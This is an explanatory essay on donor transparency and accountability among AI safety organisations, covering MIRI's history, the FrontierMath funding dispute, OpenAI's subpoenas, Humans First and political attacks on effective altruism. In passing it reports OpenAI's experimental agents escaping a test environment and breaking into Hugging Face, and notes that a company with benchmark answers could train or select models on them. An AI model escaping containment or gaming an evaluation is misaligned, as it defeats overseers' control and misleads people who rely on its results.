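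Transparify also hoped that funders would require openness from the groups they supported, but only two small funders had begun to encourage it. A similar effort might work better in AI safety, where a few funders provide much of the money. If Coefficient Giving required its grantees to publish a list of their donors, many organisations would find it hard to refuse.

Only two of the 169 think tanks had become less open by 2016, which CMI's account takes as strong evidence that openness has no drawbacks. But think tanks that expected to lose donors by naming them probably never named them, so the data don't show how disclosure would have affected them.

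There is less evidence that secrecy reduces think tanks' influence. When the Quincy Institute rated 50 leading US think tanks, 18 of them (36%) disclosed almost nothing about their donors. Such think tanks supplied 34% of the think-tank witnesses at the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024. The comparison is rough because some of the 50 don't work on foreign policy, but it gives no sign that the committee avoided secretive groups.

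The tracker now covers 75 think tanks, 30 of which disclose nothing. One of them, the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, testified to the same committee five times in one week, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*.

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, got no stars from Transparify in 2016. Two years later the Tax Justice Network, which had five, complained that the BBC still gave the institute a regular platform. According to openDemocracy, a later Who Funds You? report named the institute as Britain's most influential "dark money" think tank, although its grade had risen from E to D after it identified some of its funders.

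The public seems to care more about disclosure than broadcasters and committees do. In a 2022 survey that the Quincy Institute cites, only 48% of Americans thought think-tank and policy experts were valuable to society. The most common reason for doubting an expert was suspicion of a hidden agenda, followed by a lack of openness about who was paying. Yet On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that only 35% of the North American think tanks in its survey disclosed their funders, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa.

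### Three AI organisations compared

The ratings mostly cover established think tanks, so most AI safety organisations are unlikely to appear in them. But anyone can apply the same questions to what a group publishes. Epoch AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First Action differ in the kind of work they do and in how much they disclose.

| | Epoch AI | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Public First Action |
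|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Research | Lobbying | Election spending and advertising |
| Names funders | Yes, for gifts of $70,000 or more | Yes | No |
| Gives amounts | Yes | No | Only its total income |
| Money from companies | Accepts it and lists clients | Refuses it | Accepts it from Anthropic |
| Stars on the Quincy scale | At least 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 |

The star ratings are estimates. Epoch AI earns one star for its donor list and two for the amounts, and could earn the other two if it updates the list every year and has no large anonymous gifts. It would still fall short of Transparify's four-star standard, which covers every donor above $5,000.

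Americans for Responsible Innovation names its supporters and Public First Action doesn't, although Brad Carson co-founded both. The law can't explain the difference, because both are 501(c)(4)s. Their donors may have different worries, since someone who pays for campaign advertisements is more likely to become a target in the next election than someone who supports policy work.

Even the lobbying group's list of funders omits the amounts they give. A legislator's aide can't tell whether Coefficient Giving, the best-known funder, provides 5% of the group's budget or 90%, and so can't judge how much the group would lose by disagreeing with it.

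## Who has held AI safety organisations to account, and what followed?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has received unusually close outside scrutiny because its best-known early critic later ran a foundation that funded much of its work.

### The Singularity Institute's plan

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. For years it mainly wrote about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people and ran a conference on the subject. Its finances were in poor order. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, or 22% of that year's $541,080 budget.

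Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepted in a GiveWell blog post (2010) that AI carried enormous risks, but he didn't think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

The Singularity Institute produced its first strategic plan in 2011. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalls spending more than 100 hours on it as an intern, working with everyone on the staff. The *Strategic Plan* (2011) included nine steps towards openness, based on the guidelines of Charity Navigator, which rates charities. Among them were publishing tax returns and audited accounts, and having five independent board members. The plan set no deadlines for these steps.

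### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He used only public information and posted the critique on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters.

Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute was partly about AI. He argued that a superintelligent machine would be very dangerous even if its designers gave it a "friendly" goal, and that software which only offers answers would be safer than software which acts on them. The rest was about whether the institute was competent. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012).

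| Karnofsky's criticism | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute's arguments were weak and left basic objections unanswered | Partly true, but clear writing takes time and money |
| It had few impressive endorsements | True, because it hadn't tried hard to get them |
| It had no clear goals for others to measure it by | Quick feedback is hard to get on predictions about the next 30 years, but it should look for some |
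| Its staff overrated their own rationality | Often true, though they were still more rational than most people |
| It spent most of its time on things other than AI research | It first had to find money and talented people |
| It had let $118,803 be stolen and hadn't explained this properly | It had won court judgments for the full amount and improved its financial controls |

Karnofsky welcomed the strategic plan and the institute's new monthly updates as progress on transparency. But they still contained few checkable goals beyond basic ones, such as designing a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers. He suggested that donors who cared about such risks put their money into a fund for future use instead of giving it to the institute.

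He also offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. The institute sent fewer than 14,000, including Muehlhauser's list of what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a donor database, tracked the cost of its main projects and had three or four people watching its bank accounts. Muehlhauser admitted that many of these improvements came straight from a beginner's guide to running non-profits, and that the institute was only just reaching a "basic" level of organisation.

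The critique can't have caused all of these reforms, because many of them came first. But Karnofsky had raised some of the same complaints in a 2011 interview with the institute's staff, and the theft had also led to closer monitoring of its funds. New managers, Karnofsky's criticism and the theft all pushed the institute in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### What the institute did and didn't change

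In July 2012 the institute publicly reviewed its plan and reported completing six of the nine steps towards openness. It had published its tax returns, a list of its board members, and policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, executive pay and privacy. It was still working on a policy for keeping records.

The six completed steps mostly required the institute to publish documents. The other two would have given outsiders more power, because an auditor could have refused to approve the institute's accounts and independent board members could have outvoted its managers. The institute had not yet had its accounts audited because it first needed a bookkeeper to put them in order. It had also dropped the goal of five independent board members, on the grounds that a small board works more efficiently.

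The Singularity Institute had no audit, and a commenter on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* said a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without one. The institute replied that an audit was expensive for a charity of its size, and invited donors to earmark money for it.

In the same discussion, someone who had taken part in the board's deliberations wrote that the board decided to report the theft, despite expecting donors to react badly, because it felt it owed them honesty and didn't want a secret that others could expose. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more money to theft and told nobody. If donors punish only the charities that confess, others have a reason to stay silent.

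Comments on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* were mixed. The critique persuaded one reader who had previously heard mostly good things about the institute, while another thought it only summarised familiar doubts. Muehlhauser's long reply prompted two readers to announce gifts of $3,000 and $1,100. Karnofsky appreciated the reply but remained unconvinced, arguing that an organisation with such a broad mission had to be especially impressive.

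### What persuaded the funder?

In 2013 the institute renamed itself MIRI and turned to mathematical research. Karnofsky, meanwhile, became executive director of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and came to think that AI was more dangerous than he had believed. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) includes this change. He had also reconsidered how much weight to give metrics and feedback, which in 2012 he had faulted the institute for lacking.

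In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in unusual depth. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed four of these results. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. Open Philanthropy's staff and technical advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

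With one notable exception, reviewers found the work technically demanding but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff. The prediction may have been right, but it also meant that a bad review could not count strongly against the research.

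Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the dangers of AI when few others did. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review. That reason was the closest Open Philanthropy came to rewarding openness, and Open Philanthropy noted that it would not have justified the whole grant alone.

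The fifth result was about "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI asked the foundation to keep it confidential at the time, so no outside academic reviewed it. One foundation staff member and one adviser saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews.

MIRI later published the result. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably. The foundation had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but the review convinced it that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

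An expert's opinion of the research therefore made much more difference than MIRI's openness about its accounts or plans, which the foundation did not list among its reasons. Publishing the research still mattered, because it made the work easier for a new expert to assess. But the foundation didn't name this expert, so other donors had to trust its choice.

Smaller donors may look for different things than Open Philanthropy does. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, one donor agreed with some of Open Philanthropy's criticisms of MIRI but gave for the first time anyway, partly because MIRI was putting more effort into explaining its work.

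### Keeping research private

In November 2018 MIRI largely stopped publishing new research. Under the policy announced in its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI would keep most results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing potentially dangerous AI research.

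MIRI's main concern about publishing was that the ideas needed to control an advanced AI might also help someone build one. It would happily publish a safety idea that resembled interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors in calculations that makes software more reliable but no faster. But its ideas might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the development of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which they would resemble, and it might take years to find out.

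MIRI also argued that secrecy would speed up the research. Some staff had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't had time to work out whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. MIRI also wanted them to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to people who would probably not find them useful.

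MIRI admitted that the policy would disappoint some people and make it harder to work with outside researchers. Donors could no longer judge most of what they were paying for. A foundation that wanted to repeat the 2016 review would have to rely on whatever MIRI agreed to show it, and smaller donors would see even less. Outsiders couldn't check MIRI's main justification either, because they would need to see the research to know whether it was dangerous.

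The policy also undermined a useful form of self-assessment. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older mathematical research, predicted how much progress it would make in five areas in 2018 and later graded the published results. They fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so the grades couldn't measure MIRI's overall progress. MIRI then decided not to publish predictions for 2019 because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose.

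### Did donors punish MIRI for secrecy?

MIRI's income fell from about $5.8 million in 2017 to $5.1 million in 2018, but this is almost no evidence of the policy's effect. About $4.3 million of the 2018 total had arrived by 25 November, three days after MIRI announced it. Cryptocurrency prices had also soared in late 2017, when many holders gave generously.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $5.8 million | $5.1 million |
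| Share given in cryptocurrency | 42% | 23% |
| Cryptocurrency gifts | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| All other gifts | $3.4 million | $3.9 million |

Excluding cryptocurrency, donations rose by about 17%. The comparison is imperfect because some people who gave cryptocurrency in 2017 might otherwise have given cash. The number of donors fell by 16%, to 637, mainly because there were fewer new donors.

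MIRI's next fundraising campaign, which ended in December 2018, is a slightly better test because it came after the announcement. According to MIRI (2018), 345 donors contributed $946,981, almost twice the main target of $500,000 but less than the more ambitious $1.2 million target. Much of the money came through donation-matching schemes. Donors didn't desert MIRI at once, but the policy may still have put some off.

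MIRI's largest funder increased its support after the policy began. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a grant that eventually reached $2.65 million over two years, in addition to the money it had promised in 2017. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 the foundation gave another $7.7 million. These two grants came to $10.4 million, compared with $4.25 million for the general grants of 2016 and 2017.

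The foundation also published less explanation of its later grant. It wrote thousands of words about the $500,000 it gave in 2016, but only a few paragraphs about the much larger grant in 2019. The committee may have examined MIRI closely in private, but other donors, who had been able to learn from the first review, couldn't tell whether it had.

### What MIRI said later

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders, which they had started in 2017. This was much of the research behind the 2018 policy. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) added that MIRI would scale back this work and look for approaches with a better chance of success.

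Secrecy was not necessarily a mistake, since most research fails and publishing might have helped others build dangerous AI without making the safety work succeed. But it meant MIRI gave up some outside criticism that could have exposed the problems sooner. MIRI's staff still recognised the lack of progress and announced it themselves, although by then the foundation had supported MIRI for four years.

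They could do so without risking an immediate financial crisis. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) described MIRI's funding as good, and MIRI didn't run a fundraiser that winter. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) explains that MIRI had held no formal fundraiser since 2019 because it received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had reduced its research ambitions.

MIRI has since turned to policy work and public communication, including papers on governance and a book. This work has to be public to succeed, so outsiders can judge far more of it than they could of its earlier private research. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), one reader praised the humility it must have taken for such a prominent research group to change course.

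### Who checks AI safety organisations now?

AI safety organisations answer to several kinds of reviewer, who differ in what they can see and what they can do about it.

| Check | What the reviewer can see | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Accounts, staff records and private work | The board can replace the director or stop a project |
| Grant review | Budgets, plans and sometimes confidential results | The funder can reduce or refuse a grant |
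| Public charity assessment | Published work and anything the organisation shares | Readers can give their money elsewhere |
| Published list of mistakes | Whatever the organisation admits | Donors and critics can respond, but nothing has to happen |

A board has the most information and the strongest powers, but its members may be the managers' friends or colleagues. Adding outsiders would help only if they had time to read the accounts and were willing to disagree. The Singularity Institute's treasurer, for example, who was neither an employee nor a board member, regularly checked its bank accounts. This made a second large theft less likely, but a treasurer can't tell whether the research is any good.

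Funders can do more to judge the work, and an organisation may close if they lose confidence in it, as the Center for AI Policy did. But thorough reviews are expensive. In 2016, Open Philanthropy used staff time, four advisers and eight academics to review MIRI and decide on a $500,000 grant. For a $50,000 grant, even 100 hours of work at $100 an hour would cost a fifth of the grant.

In a small field, reviewers may know the people they are reviewing. One of the foundation's advisers, Paul Christiano, had worked with MIRI's researchers. The foundation asked for more work by newer staff, partly to avoid reviewing anything he had helped to write. This reduced the conflict of interest but gave the reviewers a less representative selection of MIRI's research.

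Public charity assessments help donors who can't do their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, publishes guides to non-profits that donors might support. Someone who assesses dozens of groups can't spend 100 hours on each, and can't make any of them hand over private documents. A good assessment can bring in money, but a group that expects a bad one can decline to cooperate.

Muehlhauser's 2012 list of mistakes was easier to write because it mostly described problems from before he and the institute's new development director were hired, and it also showed how much had improved since. MIRI's 2020 announcement is stronger evidence of honesty, because its leaders were reporting disappointing results from research they had championed. Open Philanthropy's "Notable Lessons" include Karnofsky's account of how he changed his mind, but no outsider can require a foundation to add to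 such a list or act on it.

### Can anyone audit private lobbying?

Lobbying is even harder to assess than confidential research, which a researcher can write up and show to an expert years later. A lobbyist's most important achievement may be an unrecorded conversation with a legislator's aide who will deny that it had any effect.

Lobbyists have good reasons to keep these conversations private. An aide may admit that a senator is undecided about an AI bill, or share a draft before the senator's colleagues have seen it. If the lobbyist published this, the office would stop sharing such things, and opponents would learn whom to target. But privacy also allows a group to exaggerate its influence. Donors couldn't check, for example, which draft bills the Center for AI Policy had helped to edit.

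One solution would be a confidential audit. A funder could hire an auditor whom both sides trust, show them the group's records and let them contact a random sample of the offices the group claimed to have met. If a group reported 400 meetings and had invented 40 of them, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one invented meeting. The auditor could then publish a short report without naming any office.

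This would catch invented meetings but wouldn't show whether the real ones achieved anything. An aide might politely describe a useless briefing as helpful, or refuse to give an outsider credit for a senator's idea. The auditor could check an edit by comparing the drafts from before and after the lobbyist suggested it, if the office shared them. Even then, someone else might have suggested the same change.

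MIRI's experience suggests that a suitable lobbying auditor would also be hard to find. In 2016 two reviewers saw MIRI's confidential work on logical induction, but the foundation remained unsure of the work's quality until an independent expert judged it favourably. A lobbying auditor would likewise have to be independent enough for donors to believe the report, but also well enough connected for legislators' staff to talk openly, and few people in a small field are likely to be both.

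Groups could also make their work easier to judge. Before a campaign, a group could give its auditor a sealed list of goals, such as three amendments it wanted and the offices it hoped would introduce them. Once the bill had passed or failed, the auditor could publish how many had been met. The group couldn't then change its goals to fit the result, though it could still choose easy ones.

Legislators' offices can refuse to deal with lobbyists who mislead them, but they judge lobbyists on accuracy and usefulness to the office, not on whether the lobbying makes AI safer. A group could please every office it visits by helping with bills that would have passed anyway, and its donors might never find out that its help was unnecessary.

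## What happens when funding links become public?

Funding is usually easier to trace than a lobbyist's private conversations. Even if an AI safety organisation publishes little, outsiders can often learn who funds it from grant lists, company registrations or people who have worked for it. Since 2023, a journalist, a contractor, a rival's lawyers and political opponents have all looked for such links, with very different results.

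### Fellows in Congress

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico report, revealed that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Each of the Senate majority leader's three main deputies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

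A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such fellows. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy. Some AI researchers feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms, such as bias, and towards licences that only the largest companies could afford.

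Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policies, did not select fellows for their views on long-term risks and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing or placing fellows. However, Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Senate offices that replied stressed that senators made their own decisions or that senior staff supervised the fellows.

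Much of this was already public. Horizon's website listed where its fellows worked and what they had done before, and Open Philanthropy's website described their duties, including drafting legislation. This weakens the charge of concealment, although few people in Congress would have looked. Bordelon also obtained a private email in which a researcher at RAND, a large think tank, circulated a proposal for licensing AI. The researcher had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, explained that the proposal wasn't final.

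The newspaper report doesn't seem to have hurt the programme much. A Senate committee had already hired its fellow full-time, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later described a "small army" of Horizon fellows in Washington. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress lacked staff who understood technology, and the report didn't change that.

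### The FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI had a harder time, because people had worked for it without knowing who was paying. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, its test of mathematical ability. OpenAI had funded the test, but the first four versions of Epoch AI's paper on it did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled a model called o3, which scored about 25% on the test when other models scored less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI published a new version of the paper, thanking OpenAI for its support.

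The new version didn't mention that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the test complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's summary of the post.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have refused such terms. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later conceded that the contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell all of them that an AI company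 was paying.

OpenAI's access also cast doubt on its score. A company that has the answers can train a model on them, and Besiroglu could cite only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't do so. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could also test many experimental models on the problems and keep developing whichever did best. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

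Besiroglu had written as if a set of such problems existed, but the lead mathematician said Epoch AI was still developing one. Romer criticised this confusion in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Under Epoch AI's final arrangement, OpenAI would own these 50 problems too, and would see the questions but not the solutions.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information. It now lists its contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, and discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. The list doesn't give the contract amounts, so readers still can't see how much OpenAI paid.

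Epoch AI's main donor and clients continued to trust it, although one commenter had predicted that people would stop. Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the apology, and Google DeepMind and xAI both paid it to evaluate models that year. However, large customers can negotiate their own terms, so their loyalty doesn't show whether mathematicians or ordinary readers forgave it.

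### OpenAI's subpoenas

Later in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out who funded other organisations. It was fighting a lawsuit with Elon Musk and suspected that competitors were backing some of the groups opposing its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

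One of them was Encode, which had co-sponsored California's SB 53. Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask it about him. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. They sought documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode and about its contacts with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *OpenAI #15*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Calvin's answer that no such documents existed.

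The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, received a similar demand. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston would have been happy to tell OpenAI that Musk wasn't a donor if it had asked. A published donor list would also have shown this, but it would not have satisfied the demand for private correspondence.

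OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas routine. One of its lawyers, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The search harmed even groups that denied having anything to find. Johnston reported that insurers had turned down the Midas Project because of the news coverage, a serious problem for an organisation with one employee. The subpoenas also unsettled leaders of other non-profits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. SB 53 still became law, and the Midas Project kept working. In 2026 it linked Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, to a fake news site, according to Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry.

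### Humans First

Humans First, a campaign for public control over AI, was accused of astroturfing, which means presenting an organised and funded campaign as a spontaneous grassroots one. In January 2026 two employees of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, registered the company that became Humans First. The centre also lent it start-up money.

Humans First launched in March as a non-partisan movement. Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led its conservative wing. Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the progressive wing.

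That month Jordan Schachtel argued in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists had built Humans First to sell AI regulation to conservatives. Schachtel noted that its website didn't name the two people who had registered it, and that their employer had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared a version of the story in a post viewed more than 21 million times. Musk called it "troubling". At the time, Humans First was holding a meeting for about 75 people in a New York church.

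Its organisers confirmed the main facts when NBC News asked about them for *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Jeremy Ornstein said that the centre had incubated the group and that donations from individuals would repay the loan. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped start the group, denied being a front for anyone. Although the centre had taken more than $10 million from effective altruism's best-known funder, it replied that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, the better.

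Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. But that summer, Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* found that the group hadn't repaid the loan. Kremer wouldn't say how large it was, and the group didn't answer a question about other funders.

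Schachtel was right about where Humans First came from. Professional staff set it up, paid for its start and asked around for someone to lead its conservative half. The charge applies less well to its supporters. At a New Jersey protest against a data centre in July, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people of varied politics, most of whom knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Local residents were already fighting the project and used the group's national day of protest to draw attention to it. If Humans First had named the centre behind it on its website from the start, Schachtel would have had much less to expose.

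After the attack, Humans First became an explicitly conservative group in April, with Kremer as chair, and its progressive wing began to split off. According to Transformer, the criticism played a significant role in this. Kremer gave the more practical reason that the left and right talk to their supporters differently. The Dossier treated the change as a confession. Allen left because of the split, and McCoy left later.

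The group still faced criticism after it became conservative. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cited a July Fox News review that found a Green Party chapter among the protest organisers and small crowds at five events. Yet more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, had signed the group's letter in May asking Trump to examine and approve powerful AI models before their release, and Kremer was still meeting legislators in late July.

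Some of the accusers are no more open about their own funding. Schachtel also advises Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports the Trump administration's AI policy and, as Transformer notes, conceals its funding. Readers could fairly ask who was paying on that side too, though the concealment doesn't make Schachtel's account of Humans First wrong.

### The campaign against effective altruism

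In September 2026, just after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked the whole movement. Trump dismissed the danger from AI as a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes Sacks, who accused groups linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness.

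The following week, a memo attacking the movement began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House. The adviser portrayed effective altruism as a cult-like fringe that puts "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. The adviser also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement.

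The family connection in the memo is real. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. But both Amodeis deny being effective altruists. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without connecting any of them to Dario. None of this shows whether his warnings about AI are correct.

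Leaders of effective altruism responded by talking more. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misread and that it could explain them better. He also objected to treating effective altruism and AI safety as the same thing, since global health had received much more of the movement's money for years.

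### Do the funding maps show coordination?

Critics have added up the money behind AI safety several times, with very different totals. In a post on X, preserved in *Test Information Space*, the AI commentator Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that two earlier summaries of public data had reached $500 million and $883 million. Adding $665 million for the Future of Life Institute raised them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so that one organisation accounts for between 43% and 57% of the revised totals. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Sacks was blaming a $1 billion network for Americans' dislike of AI.

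The Bull Moose Project, a Trump-aligned group, counted $5.9 billion over six years. That is about four times Weiss-Blatt's larger total because it covers much more than AI safety, including left-of-centre political causes, lobbying and other grants to non-profits.

The Stanford Review, a student publication, went further and alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for slowing AI down. Its account begins in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It ends in September, when researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for slower development.

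| Alleged step | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter | Encode helped to organise it and publishes the names of its funders | The funders planned it |
| A donation by one of the letter's other organisers | It went to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that Public First Action funds | It shows a tie to Anthropic |
| METR and Redwood Research's report on the break-in | Its authors had worked for or with groups in the movement | They wrote it to support a slowdown |
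| Coxon's resignation | A newspaper published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon's first post | Effective altruists arranged the publicity |

The second inference fails if Public First Action kept to the terms of Anthropic's gifts, which bar spending on candidates' elections. The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence, because someone must have arranged the interview in advance. But people who resign in protest often arrange interviews in advance, and the interview doesn't connect the resignation to the earlier events. A plan covering the whole summer would also have required that OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face and that OpenAI invite METR and Redwood to investigate. Musk, who had spread the accusation against Humans First in March, endorsed Amodei's essay in September.

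Much of the remaining evidence consists of shared donors, old jobs, forum accounts and personal relationships. In a field with one dominant funder, a shared donor proves very little about coordination. If one foundation supports six of ten groups that never speak to each other, 15 of the 45 possible pairs share a funder. If it supports nine, 36 pairs do. Better evidence of coordination would be a joint plan, a grant agreement that requires a campaign, or staff of one group setting up another. The evidence on Humans First meets that standard, but the evidence for most of the links on the Stanford Review's map doesn't.

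Critics could point out that groups with the same funder may end up with similar views even if nobody gives them orders. A foundation tends to choose people who share its outlook, and its grantees learn what it likes to support. If ten grantees sign a letter, a legislator shouldn't count that as ten independent opinions.

The movement itself published most of the information used to map these funding links. Encode names its funders, Coefficient Giving describes its grants online, and many effective altruists post on a public forum under their real names. Humans First's registration records were an exception, because the law required them. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* used the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's published accounts to calculate Tarbell's average payment per funded article. Nobody could map Public First Action's anonymous donors in the same way. Groups that disclose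 their funding therefore look like the centre of the network, whether or not they are.

The same money supports some of the journalists who cover these disputes. The Dossier complained that Tarbell pays the NBC News reporter who wrote about Humans First. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which still published the unflattering story about the unpaid loan and disclosed the funding in the same article.

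### Did the attacks do any damage?

Public worry about AI seems to have grown during the campaign. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The pollster David Shor, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI gained as much importance to voters in one week that autumn as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about the same as crime.

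These polls don't show that the attacks failed. The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation were alarming people at the same time, and concern might have risen further without the campaign. The questions were also about AI, not the organisations that warn of it, and someone can fear the technology while distrusting effective altruists.

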